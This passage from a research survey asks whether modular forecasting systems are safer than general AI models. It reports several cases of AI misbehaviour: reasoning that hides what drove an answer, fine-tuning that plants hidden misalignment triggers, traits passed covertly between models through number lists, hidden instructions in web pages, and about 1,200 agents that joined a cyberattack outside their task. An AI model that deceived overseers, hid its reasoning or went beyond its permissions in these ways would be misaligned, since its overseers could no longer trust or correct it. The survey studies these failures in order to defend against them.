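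Even when each expert is assigned a subject in advance, the router may not send that subject's problems to it. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) joined a general expert with experts trained separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. The router sent one set of mathematics problems mainly to the code and general experts. *Self-MoE* (2024) reports a closer match between tasks and named experts. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) explicitly rewarded such a match during training. Each task then went mostly to one expert, and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training.

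EMO's developers suggest that a monitor could flag a mathematics answer that relied on creative-writing experts. They did not test this.

### Leakage through the interface

Separate models joined by code may not fully avoid this problem. People have named the quantities these models exchange, but a number can contain more information than its name suggests. Researchers call this leakage, and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. The first part of such a model predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as the colour of a bird's wing. The second part uses only those concepts to predict the answer, such as the species.

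*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model classified handwritten digits as odd or even. The second part of the model received only two concepts, which should have helped little with most digits, yet the model was highly accurate.

It could do this because the first part passed on probabilities. Suppose the two concepts are "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". An 8 looks slightly like a 3, so the first part might give it probabilities of 4% and 0.1%. A 9 looks slightly like a 4, so it might get 0.1% and 4%. A human would read both pairs as "neither", but the second part can learn that the first pair usually comes from an even digit and the second from an odd one.

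Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues found in 2021 that leakage occurs when developers train both parts together. Joint training rewards the first part for passing on anything that improves the final answer. Later that year, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* showed that leakage also occurs when the first part finishes training before the second begins. Even meaningless concepts, defined by dividing the data at random, carried a lot of information when the model passed them on as probabilities.

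The same could happen between the harvest and trade modules. In the earlier example, two provinces each had a 30% chance of a failed harvest, one from drought and the other from a flood that would also cut the road from the port. If developers trained the modules together to predict food crises, the harvest module could learn to report 30.1% for a drought and 30.2% for a flood, and the trade module could learn to use the last digit to distinguish them. The forecasts would improve, but an agronomist who checked the log would see two ordinary forecasts of about 30%.

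*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about other concepts, such as the flood, from leakage about the final answer. The second kind occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, and Y is the final answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

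*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it does not directly harm performance. The paper proposes training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the model's versions of them. If the second predicts the final answer better, the model's concepts are leaking. Developers of the food-crisis system could similarly test whether the harvest module's forecasts predict past crises better than the actual harvests do.

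*Promises and Pitfalls* tried three remedies: training the parts one after the other, adding unnamed channels for the extra information, and making the concepts uncorrelated. None of them fully worked. Other remedies have costs for a forecasting system:

- **Passing on only yes or no.** *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the unintended information that probabilities carry and yes-or-no concepts do not. But a harvest module that reported only "no failure" would recreate the best-guess interface that lowered the crisis forecast from 14% to 5%. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points would lose less.
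- **Training the second part on true values.** The trade module would then never learn to read the last digit. But it would also never learn to allow for the harvest module's errors, and the climate emulators in SamudrACE became much more accurate when one of them trained on the other's actual output.

In the flood example, developers could instead add the cause of the expected failure to the interface. The trade module would get the information it needs, and people could see that information too.

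### Dividing the credit between modules

An overseer may also want to know how much each module contributed to a forecast. FACTS-MAS could calculate each agent's contribution exactly, since its final forecast was a weighted average of the agents' forecasts. When modules interact, there is no single right way to divide the forecast among them.

Suppose the system forecasts a 5% chance of crisis when it uses long-run averages instead of the weather and politics modules. Adding only the weather module leaves the forecast at 5%, because imports would make up for the drought it predicts. Adding only the politics module also leaves it at 5%, because a normal harvest would make an export ban harmless. With both modules, the forecast rises to 25%.

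Together, the two modules add 20 percentage points. Removing either one eliminates the whole gain, so measuring their contributions this way gives a total of 40 points, twice the actual gain. If we instead measure what each module adds alone, the total is zero.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to this problem in 1953. A module's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the modules could join. The weather module adds 0 points if it joins first and 20 if it joins second, so its value is 10. The politics module's value is also 10, and the two values add up to the correct total of 20.

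The three methods measure different things. Removing a module shows what would happen if it failed or someone switched it off. Adding it alone shows whether it is useful without the other module. Shapley values divide the total fairly between the modules, but in this example, adding or removing a module never changes the forecast by 10 points.

Shapley values can also hide an important difference. Suppose instead that both modules had read the same report of a coming famine, so either one alone would raise the forecast to 25%.

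| | Neither | Weather only | Politics only | Both | Cost of removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules need each other | 5% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 20 points | 10 points |
| Modules repeat each other | 5% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 points | 10 points |

If a forecast depends on a particular module, a fault in that module is enough to ruin it. If another module can do the same job, it makes up for the fault. Someone looking for weak points should therefore test what happens when modules are removed, including several at once.

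The traced forecast is between these extremes. The recorded rain alone raised the forecast by 18 points, the export ban alone by 10, and both together by 48. The Shapley values are 28 for the rain and 20 for the ban. Calculating exact Shapley values generally requires a forecast for every possible set of modules, or 16 forecasts for four modules and more than a million for 20. The values also depend on what replaces a missing module's output, such as average rain or last year's rain.

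Even an exact division of credit may not predict what happens when someone changes the system. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, gave the routers in two small language models a shared memory that the experts could not read. Each layer added an update to the memory, so its effect on a later routing choice could be divided exactly among the earlier updates. The routers relied heavily on the memory, and removing its contribution changed the chosen pair of experts in 88% of decisions in one model and 70% in the other.

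But when Javat and Kazakov deleted single updates and let the model continue, a measure of the routing's sensitivity to each update predicted the effects better than the exact shares did. Deleting an update also changes everything the model computes afterwards. They describe their record as exact for the memory but not a complete causal explanation, because the routers also use the model's ordinary internal data.

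### Whether an orchestrator's explanation is accurate

An orchestrator can write an explanation of its forecast, for example that a dry season and a likely export ban have raised the risk. This explanation is the easiest record to read, but it may not describe what determined the forecast.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how these cues influenced language models that never mentioned them in their written reasoning. Models trained to reason at length mention such influences more often, but they still frequently omit them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on hints mentioned them less than 20% of the time.

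Researchers can also test whether a model needs its written reasoning by removing or changing it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several such tests, including asking for the answer without the reasoning, inserting a mistake into the reasoning, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the written reasoning. The reasoning may still be correct, since a model can know the answer to an easy question and also explain it correctly. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* concludes that the role of the reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task.

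These tests mostly used planted hints and questions with known answers, and newer models may behave differently. But a prediction market price could act as a hint to a forecasting system. An orchestrator with web search might find a market that puts the chance of a food crisis at 14%, copy that number, and justify it with two paragraphs about rain and trade. The log would show that it had opened the page, but not that its forecast came from the market.

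Modules make such explanations easier to test, because developers can change one input and rerun the orchestrator. Suppose they raise the chance of a failed harvest from 30% to 60%. The fixed program described at the start would raise its forecast from 14% to 23%. If an orchestrator attributes its forecast to the harvest risk but still gives 14%, its explanation is probably wrong. If they change the market price instead and the forecast moves with it, they have found the real cause. They should repeat each run several times, because a language model's answers vary.

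A simpler solution is to let ordinary code calculate the final number and use the language model only to describe the calculation. People could then check the description against the code. However, the language model could no longer correct the forecast for something the modules missed.

### Reading a general model directly

Overseers might not need modules if researchers could interpret a general model's internal computation. Sparse autoencoders, which *RouterInterp* used to study experts, also work on dense models. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal state into words as the model generates each token of its reasoning. They trained a classifier on these descriptions to detect where the written reasoning stops matching the computation, and report that the method works across datasets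 and types of model.

These methods still miss a lot. Researchers can measure how much by replacing some of a model's internal numbers with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them and seeing how much worse the model performs. When Park and colleagues did this to Gemma 2, a small dense model from Google, its average score on eight tests fell from 57.1% to 47.3% or 33.7%, depending on which numbers they replaced. Users don't have to accept this drop in performance, because developers can read the autoencoder's features while the original model produces the answers.

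Modular systems need this research too. If the harvest module is a large neural network, the interface shows that it forecast 30%, but people need other methods to find out whether it relied on rain or on a fault in the satellite images.

Developers can also get some of what an interface provides from a general model, by asking it for the separate chances of a failed harvest, an export ban and a crisis, then comparing all three with what happens. But a coded system calculates its final forecast from the intermediate ones, whereas a general model may give intermediate forecasts that don't affect its final one.

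The experiments on experts and neurons measured how easy a model's parts are to describe or separate, but making them easier to describe or separate may not help people catch more bad forecasts. Researchers could test this more directly by planting the same faults, such as harvest data for the wrong year or a false report of an export ban, in a modular system and a general one. Reviewers would get the modules' records for the modular system, and the written reasoning and internal features for the general one. The researchers could then compare how many faults the reviewers found, how long they took, and how often they blamed the wrong cause.

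## What a narrow model cannot know or do

Reviewers will miss some faults in any design. The second safety argument for modules is that a narrow module can do only limited harm even when reviewers miss its faults. This argument is much weaker for the many modules that look narrow but are built on general models.

### How narrowness limits harm

A model might do serious harm because it pursues a harmful aim itself, or because it serves a person who has one. In both cases it needs relevant knowledge, an output that can affect the world, enough time to carry out a plan, and access to the right systems. Developers can restrict all four:

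- A harvest module trained on rain, soil and yields has no information about computer networks or about the people who read its forecasts.
- If its task is to return a probability rounded to the nearest percentage point, it has only 101 possible outputs, which leaves no room for an argument or a piece of code.
- If training scores each forecast separately and the module keeps no memory between questions, nothing rewards a plan that needs several forecasts to succeed. A module can forecast the year 2040 and still have a short horizon in this sense.
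- If its permissions cover only one input file and one output file, it cannot open a network connection or start another program.

A model with these limits can still be dangerous if its subject is dangerous. A single output from a model trained only to design viruses could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The limits also don't prevent bad forecasts. People can die if a harvest module fails to predict a drought, even though the module has no aims.

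### Drexler's services and the case for specialisation

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services. He argues that people value AI for particular services, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every ability. A collection of bounded services could therefore do everything a general agent could, provided that one of the services develops new ones.

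Drexler also argues that optimising a bounded service makes it safer. If developers penalise a translation model for wasted computation, it has little computation to spare for anything except translation. Developers can also apply limits without understanding the model's internals, such as controlling what information goes in, compressing the model so that it retains less, and restarting it from a saved copy so that it keeps nothing from earlier tasks. But he concedes that people could misuse such services directly or use them to build a dangerous general agent.

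*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) starts from computer security, where engineers give each part of a system only the access it needs. A model answering questions needs its input and some hardware, but not the internet, the file system or the webcam. Restricting its access limits the damage someone can do by hacking it. The paper adds that general models are easier to attack, partly because malicious examples are harder to spot in very mixed training data.

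The main caveat is that an attacker can still use a language model that has no network access to spread a worm if a program sends the model's text as email without checking it.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system specialised if outsiders can ask it to do only a few tasks, however large it is inside. By that definition, a leading general model is specialised if users reach it through a web form that accepts only harvest questions. The form limits what users can request but doesn't change what the model has learned, so anyone who steals the weights gets the general model.

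They also acknowledge that Stein's paradox is a statistical argument for generality. Someone who estimates three or more unrelated averages can reduce the total expected squared error by adjusting each estimate using the others, whatever the true values are. They reply that learning from everything at once takes more computation and lets one poisoned dataset affect every estimate.

### The objections

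In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that Drexler's services would be hard to make safe individually if they were powerful, and hard to combine into something that can compete with a single general system if they were weak. He also argues that many tasks don't split neatly. While writing his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share such an impression. He expects interfaces that people can understand to lose out to ones that the system learns for itself.

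On event forecasting, the evidence so far mostly supports Ngo's view. The leading systems use general models for every subject, and the clearest test of country specialists showed only a small gain, which may have come from voting. In physical forecasting, by contrast, the weather module passes only a few quantities to the harvest module, so separating them does little harm. Specialised models of numerical series are also competitive with general ones.

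Other critics say that foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, made Drexler's picture outdated soon after he published it. Training a separate model for every service is wasteful if developers can adapt one base model to all of them. If training a base takes 100 units of compute and each adaptation takes one, four modules take 104 units, compared with 400 for four models trained separately. However, a fault in the shared base can reappear in every module.

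One reply is that Drexler wanted to limit tasks more than knowledge. His report includes a chapter on how broad knowledge of the world can support a safe, bounded service, using translation as the example. His proposal then still holds, but without the first limit in the list above. A better reply for forecasting is that the cost argument applies mainly to language models. A small harvest model costs little to train from scratch, so sharing a base model would save little.

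Ngo's last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that something has to choose and combine the services for each new task, and doing this well may require a broad understanding of the world and long-term planning. If that overseer had harmful goals, it could use every service to pursue them. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services, so the question is again whether its work can be split up.

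### Forecasting without models of people

Knowledge about people may be more dangerous for an AI system to have than other knowledge. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant suggest more work on advanced AI that does not model human preferences or thinking. They worry most about losing independent checks. People judge a proposal partly by whether it looks good, and a system that has learned what looks good to them can make a bad proposal look good.

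Suppose half of a system's proposals are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved proposals are good. If the system learns what reviewers like and gets 60% of its bad proposals approved, only 60% of the approved proposals are good.

Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with an accurate model of people would need only a small change to manipulate them, so an ordinary bug could do more harm. They also accept that human models are hard to avoid. Even a plan for a city's buses depends on what passengers want, and a system that knows nothing about people may be hard to put to good use.

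The weather module can avoid modelling people entirely. The harvest module nearly can, although harvests depend partly on what farmers decide to plant. The politics module can't, because people decide whether to ban exports under pressure from other people, and forecasting a ban requires modelling them.

Developers could still choose how detailed that model is. They could train the politics module only on tables of past bans, grain prices and election dates. It would learn roughly when governments ban exports but not how a reader responds to an argument. This would make its forecasts less accurate, because much of the evidence for a coming ban is in speeches and news reports, where general language models have the biggest advantage.

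### Powerful predictors and Scientist AI

A model that only predicts can be dangerous if it is good enough. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) considers how to get useful work from a very capable predictor. Such a model might be a deceptive agent, or it might accurately predict something harmful. For example, if users ask for a research paper from 2040, the most likely author may be an AI. If that AI is malicious, an accurate prediction of the paper will include the manipulative content it would write.

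The risk rises when users ask for something more impressive. Suppose a malicious AI will write 1% of future reports on famine, and people will write the rest. If half of the AI's reports contain a complete plan for ending famine but only one in 1,000 human reports does, a report with such a plan has an 83% chance of coming from the malicious AI. Asking for the probability of a food crisis avoids most of this risk because the model doesn't have to imitate an author, but the forecast can still affect the outcome it predicts.

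Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a predictor that knows about everything but has no goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design, called Scientist AI. Its Predictor estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given its starting assumptions and its data. Three features are meant to prevent it from acquiring aims:

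1. The training data distinguish a fact from a claim. If a minister denies planning an export ban, an ordinary language model learns to write denials like it. The Predictor instead gets the record "the minister said this", and has to explain why.
2. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Retraining a food-crisis model on outcomes that its own warnings had changed would appear to break this rule.
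3. Separate code decides what to release, and it withholds an answer that would raise the risk of harm too much. The measure is the rise in the logarithm of the odds of harm. If answering raised the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, this would be about 0.7, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. For serious harm to get past the safeguard, a Predictor would have to underestimate it in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible models do this and that training does not directly favour them. Nobody has yet tested the proof's assumptions on a working system. The paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but gives no algorithm for it. That step would be especially hard for politics, where nearly all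 the text comes from people with something to gain.

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, acknowledges in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the two governments in September 2026. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that their first use will be to check and block risky actions by other AI systems.

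Scientist AI and narrow modules protect against different risks. If Scientist AI works, it won't pursue harmful goals, but someone who stole it could still use it to answer dangerous questions. A weather model would be of little use to the thief, regardless of what its training rewarded.

### Whether fine-tuning makes a model narrow

Many modules are fine-tuned language models, and experiments since 2025 show that fine-tuning does little to narrow them. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

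In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect without insecure code, by training models on 6,000 pieces of bad advice on any of eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. The researchers also produced the misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer.

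The broad behaviour seems to come from the general model's original training. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that responds to toxic characters in text. Strengthening it made normal GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of similar patterns in open models and found recurring stories about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a small set of such patterns during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

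A harvest model trained from scratch on rain and yields has seen no malicious characters that it could imitate. If its training data are wrong, it will forecast harvests badly, but it has no way to start recommending crimes. This is a strong inference from how the effect works in language models, not the result of a direct test.

Fine-tuning can also undo the damage. In OpenAI's tests, about 200 examples of good behaviour removed the misalignment that came from insecure code. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that such repairs can hide the problem (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026). They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to format its answers as Python strings, as in the code examples, the rate was 22.3%.

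A subject can also trigger misaligned answers. In another test, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model answered "I feel bored on a road trip" harmlessly, but when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

This is a problem for modules, because the questions a module gets in use nearly always resemble its training data. If the politics module had been trained on a few hundred malicious examples about export bans, a general safety test might find nothing, even though every real question about export bans would contain the trigger. Developers should therefore test each module with the prompts and formats that the system actually sends it.

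How much a model changes depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. Their score for each behaviour is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. A rise from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.5, since it uses up half of the room for getting worse.

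The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests, so part of its score may reflect mistakes rather than malicious behavior. Because of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, fine-tuning left much of the network unchanged, which may explain its near-zero score. Deception increased in every model, even those that otherwise changed little.

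When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on good answers to the same prompts, the scores stayed close to zero. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that the effect is more fragile than earlier work implied. In its tests, a few good examples seemed to remove the effect at once, but this result depended largely on differences in answer length. A harvest module fine-tuned on accurate records is therefore unlikely to become malicious, but it may still be able to deceive people, and tests on harvest questions alone would not reveal that.

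### Traits that pass between modules

Modules with the same base model can also affect each other through data that look harmless. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and about 60% of the time afterwards. They called this subliminal learning. Harmful traits also passed through number lists, but the effect generally did not occur when the teacher and student had different base models.

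A simplified calculation shows why the base matters. Suppose the teacher differs from the shared base by a small change in its weights, d. On the number lists, its outputs then differ from the base's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the outputs depend on the weights. If the student starts from the same base and learns to reduce the squared difference, its first step is in the direction JᵀJd. The part of this step that points along d is proportional to

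dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which can never be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, even if the lists have nothing to do with owls. With a different base, the student has a different J, and the argument fails.

The effect is less reliable than it first seemed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models using LoRA, which trains a small correction to frozen weights. With a correction of rank 32, a Qwen model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%. The effect was weaker at much lower and higher ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also nearly disappeared, with the wolf named in 12.9% of answers, when they fine-tuned the student with Qwen's usual opening instruction and tested it without one.

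Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on traits, but a modular system could easily meet the conditions for it. Developers can use LoRA to make several modules from one base with little compute, and a fixed program sends each module the same opening instruction in training and in use. If developers then train the trade module on the harvest module's forecasts, as the climate teams trained one emulator on another's output, a trait could pass between them in columns of ordinary numbers, and a reader of the log would find nothing odd. Developers can prevent this by using different base models for modules that learn from each other, or by training at least one of them from scratch.

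### Keeping knowledge out

Language modules need broad training, but developers can still try to leave out particular subjects or store knowledge of those subjects where they can remove it later. Researchers have tried four main methods.

The simplest way to limit what a model knows is to filter its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters.

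Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the documents but controls which weights learn from them. In normal training, every example can change every weight. Here, the change to weight i after example x is

−η × mᵢ(x) × ∂L/∂wᵢ,

where η is the step size, L is the loss and mᵢ(x) is a mask that the developers choose. If the mask is 0 for most weights whenever x is about viruses, the knowledge collects in the few weights where it is 1, and developers can delete those after training.

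Anthropic's selective gradient masking, which Igor Shilov and colleagues described in December 2025, is a stricter version. Examples labelled as dangerous change only the removable weights. Unlabelled examples can change all the model's weights, so what the model learns from dangerous text that the labelling missed still tends to end up in the removable ones.

In FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, each dataset owner privately trains a whole expert alongside a frozen copy of a shared public model. The institute then joins the experts into a mixture without training them together, and anyone running the model can leave out any of them.

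| Method | What it removed | Cost | How well the removal held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Knowledge related to biological threats | Under 1% of the training computation, with no measured loss on other subjects | Through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject |
| Gradient routing | Stories about forests, in a very small model; virology, in a larger one | Somewhat worse performance on other text | Brief retraining did not fully restore the forest stories |
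| Selective gradient masking | Biology, in a small model trained on Wikipedia | About 5% more computation for the same general ability | Recovery took seven times as many steps as after a common method of unlearning |
| FlexOlmo | One owner's data, such as news articles | Worse results on that subject and little change elsewhere | The removed data no longer affect the model, but other experts may cover the same facts |

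The best evidence that removal can last comes from filtering, because O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood extensive further training on the missing subject. But filtering sometimes removes less. When Anthropic filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 2025, a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about them fell by only a third. The gradient methods still need tests at the size of current leading models. Their advantage is that a developer could keep one version with the virology for approved laboratories and release another without it.

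A model can still use knowledge it lacks if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use facts about biological threats when these were in the prompt, so web search could undo much of the benefit of filtering.

The food-crisis system would lose almost nothing if weapons biology were filtered out of its training data, because no module needs it. Persuasion is much harder to filter out, because it has no vocabulary of its own and a politics module trained without any arguments would be bad at forecasting politics.

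### When a general model runs the system

The containment argument is strongest when an ordinary program connects modules that developers trained from scratch. If the orchestrator is a general language model instead (Ngo's overseer), some of the limits on what the system can know or do no longer hold, because the model has broad knowledge, can write anything, and can call every module.

| Limit | Does it survive a general orchestrator? |
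|---|---|
| A stolen weather module is useful only for weather | Yes |
| A hacked module can reach only its own files | Yes, if code outside the orchestrator enforces this |
| Secret data, such as a country's grain reserves, stay inside one module | Partly, since repeated questions can reveal them |
| The system lacks dangerous knowledge | Only if the orchestrator and its search results lack it too |
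| The system can't write persuasive text or computer code | No |
| The system can't pursue a plan over many steps | No, unless developers restrict its memory and number of calls |

Permissions hold up best because they don't depend on the orchestrator's knowledge or goals. For example, Gemini tried to reach outside services from Google's offline Python environment and failed. A much more capable model might find a flaw in such a barrier, so the permissions have to cover the orchestrator as well as the modules. An orchestrator that forecasts food crises needs to read news and call four models, but it doesn't need to send email, change the modules' weights or edit its own log.

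The interface also affects what a module can send to the orchestrator. Suppose the politics module reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction to report no risk and to visit a certain address. If the module sends the orchestrator a written summary, the summary may include the instruction. If the interface accepts only a probability between 0 and 1, the page can still distort the forecast, but the instruction can't reach the orchestrator through the module. This is the check on outputs that El-Mhamdi and colleagues call for. It works only if the orchestrator doesn't read the page itself.

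Developers can keep more of the containment by using the orchestrator less. Most questions to a food-crisis system are the same every month, with new data for another country, so a fixed program can answer them. A general model could help design that program and handle unusual questions, such as what happens if an epidemic closes the ports. For those questions, developers would rely on the general model's own alignment and permissions, much as they would without modules.

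## Whether safe modules make a safe system

Limits on each module do not automatically limit the whole system. A module may be harmless only because it lacks something that another module has, and joining the two removes that protection.

### Two harmless modules and a harmful result

Suppose developers add two modules to the food-crisis system. A health module forecasts malnutrition from clinic records, which contain no names but give each patient's village, sex and date of birth. An aid module forecasts demand for rations from a list of recipients that gives their names and the same three details. Neither module alone can reveal which illness a named person has, but someone with access to both can find out by matching the records.

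The match would usually work. If a village has 2,000 people whose dates of birth are spread evenly over 60 years, there are 60 × 365 × 2 = 43,800 possible combinations of sex and date of birth, so the chance that nobody else shares a given person's combination is about 96%. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used a match like this, between hospital data and a voter list, to identify the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts.

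*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves the general point with a simple model. A capability is anything a system has or can do. A rule S → T means that a system with everything in S gains everything in T. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything a system that starts with A has after applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

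Let u₁ be the clinic records, u₂ the list of recipients, and f the forbidden knowledge of a named person's illness. The only rule is {u₁, u₂} → {f}. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁},  cl({u₂}) = {u₂},  but  cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Each set is safe but their union is not, which proves that safe sets do not always combine into a safe set. The counterexample needs a rule with at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, the joined system could reach only what at least one of its parts could already reach alone. Spera acknowledges that logicians and computer security researchers have known similar results for decades.

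In the model, joined modules share everything they have, capabilities never disappear, and someone has listed every rule and every forbidden result. Developers can break the first assumption on purpose. If the aid module reports only the number of recipients in each district, nobody can use it to match records.

The theorem also does not show how often safe modules combine into an unsafe system. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using tools and found rules with several preconditions in 42.6% of them. But most such rules are harmless, like the one in the paper's travel assistant example that requires both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. The 42.6% therefore does not measure how often combining tools leads to harm.

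The theorem also doesn't prevent developers from checking the whole system. A computer can calculate the closure quickly once it has the rules, but writing the rules is hard because someone has to notice that dates of birth connect the two databases. Someone with harmful aims could also combine models from different developers, none of whom could check the combination.

### Why a list of approved modules is not enough

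Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no list of approved agents can determine which pairs are safe. A regulator who certified modules one at a time therefore could not assume that the ones that passed were safe to combine.

One thought experiment has a series of senders and receivers. Sender k sends the number k to its partner and stops. Receiver k runs a dangerous program if it gets the number k, and otherwise does nothing. With 10 senders and 10 receivers, 10 of the 100 possible pairs are dangerous.

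For these agents, no list of approved agents can allow every safe pair and exclude every dangerous one. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a list that allows both pairs must include all four agents. But that list also allows sender 1 to be combined with receiver 1, which is dangerous.

Here, "safe alone" means safe when no messages arrive. Receiver 1 would fail a test that sent it a 1, so testers should try the messages the interface allows. A module that accepts only whole percentages needs 101 tests to cover every possible message. If it also stores earlier messages, covering every sequence of three takes about a million tests.

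Franco and Gershenson also consider a row of simple agents that each remember only four items. Checking every possible state of one agent takes little time, but deciding whether the whole row is safe is PSPACE-complete, which means that no one knows a fast general method for it. Franco and Gershenson do not argue that safe agents are impossible. Their result describes the worst case, and a particular chain of four forecasting models may be easy to check.

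Franco and Gershenson also describe a recent hacking incident in which one agent opened an unauthorised message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 90% of those active on the board took part in a cyberattack, although they recognised that it was outside their task. Franco and Gershenson think the behaviour spread from agent to agent through the messages. A harvest module that can only return a probability could not have joined in, but an orchestrator with web access might have.

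### General ability from many limited agents

A network of agents might also gain general intelligence that none of its members has. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task people routinely do. They suggest AGI might first appear as "patchwork AGI", spread across many agents with different skills.

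Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent plans the work, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The first agent then writes the report. They expect such networks to grow because specialised agents can be cheaper than a leading general model, and because shared communication standards make agents easier to connect. General ability could build up slowly, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. People might not notice it at first because nobody would have built it on purpose.

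This example is out of date, because a single leading model can now search for filings, read them and run code. Tomašev and colleagues would recognise patchwork AGI by looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across many kinds of thinking. They would also track how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities and whether stable groups of closely connected agents form.

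A fair test would compare a network with its best member, giving both the same tools and amount of computation. The hypothesis would gain support if a group of limited specialists passed a broad range of tests that the best of them failed. Finding that teams helped only with work that divides easily, or that their advantage shrank as single models improved, would weaken it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if connecting agents remained expensive, the network would stay sparse and the risk would come later.

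The worry applies more to networks of language models than to narrow forecasting models joined by ordinary code, because the joined forecasting models still could not write an argument or plan a project.

### Measurements of agents working together

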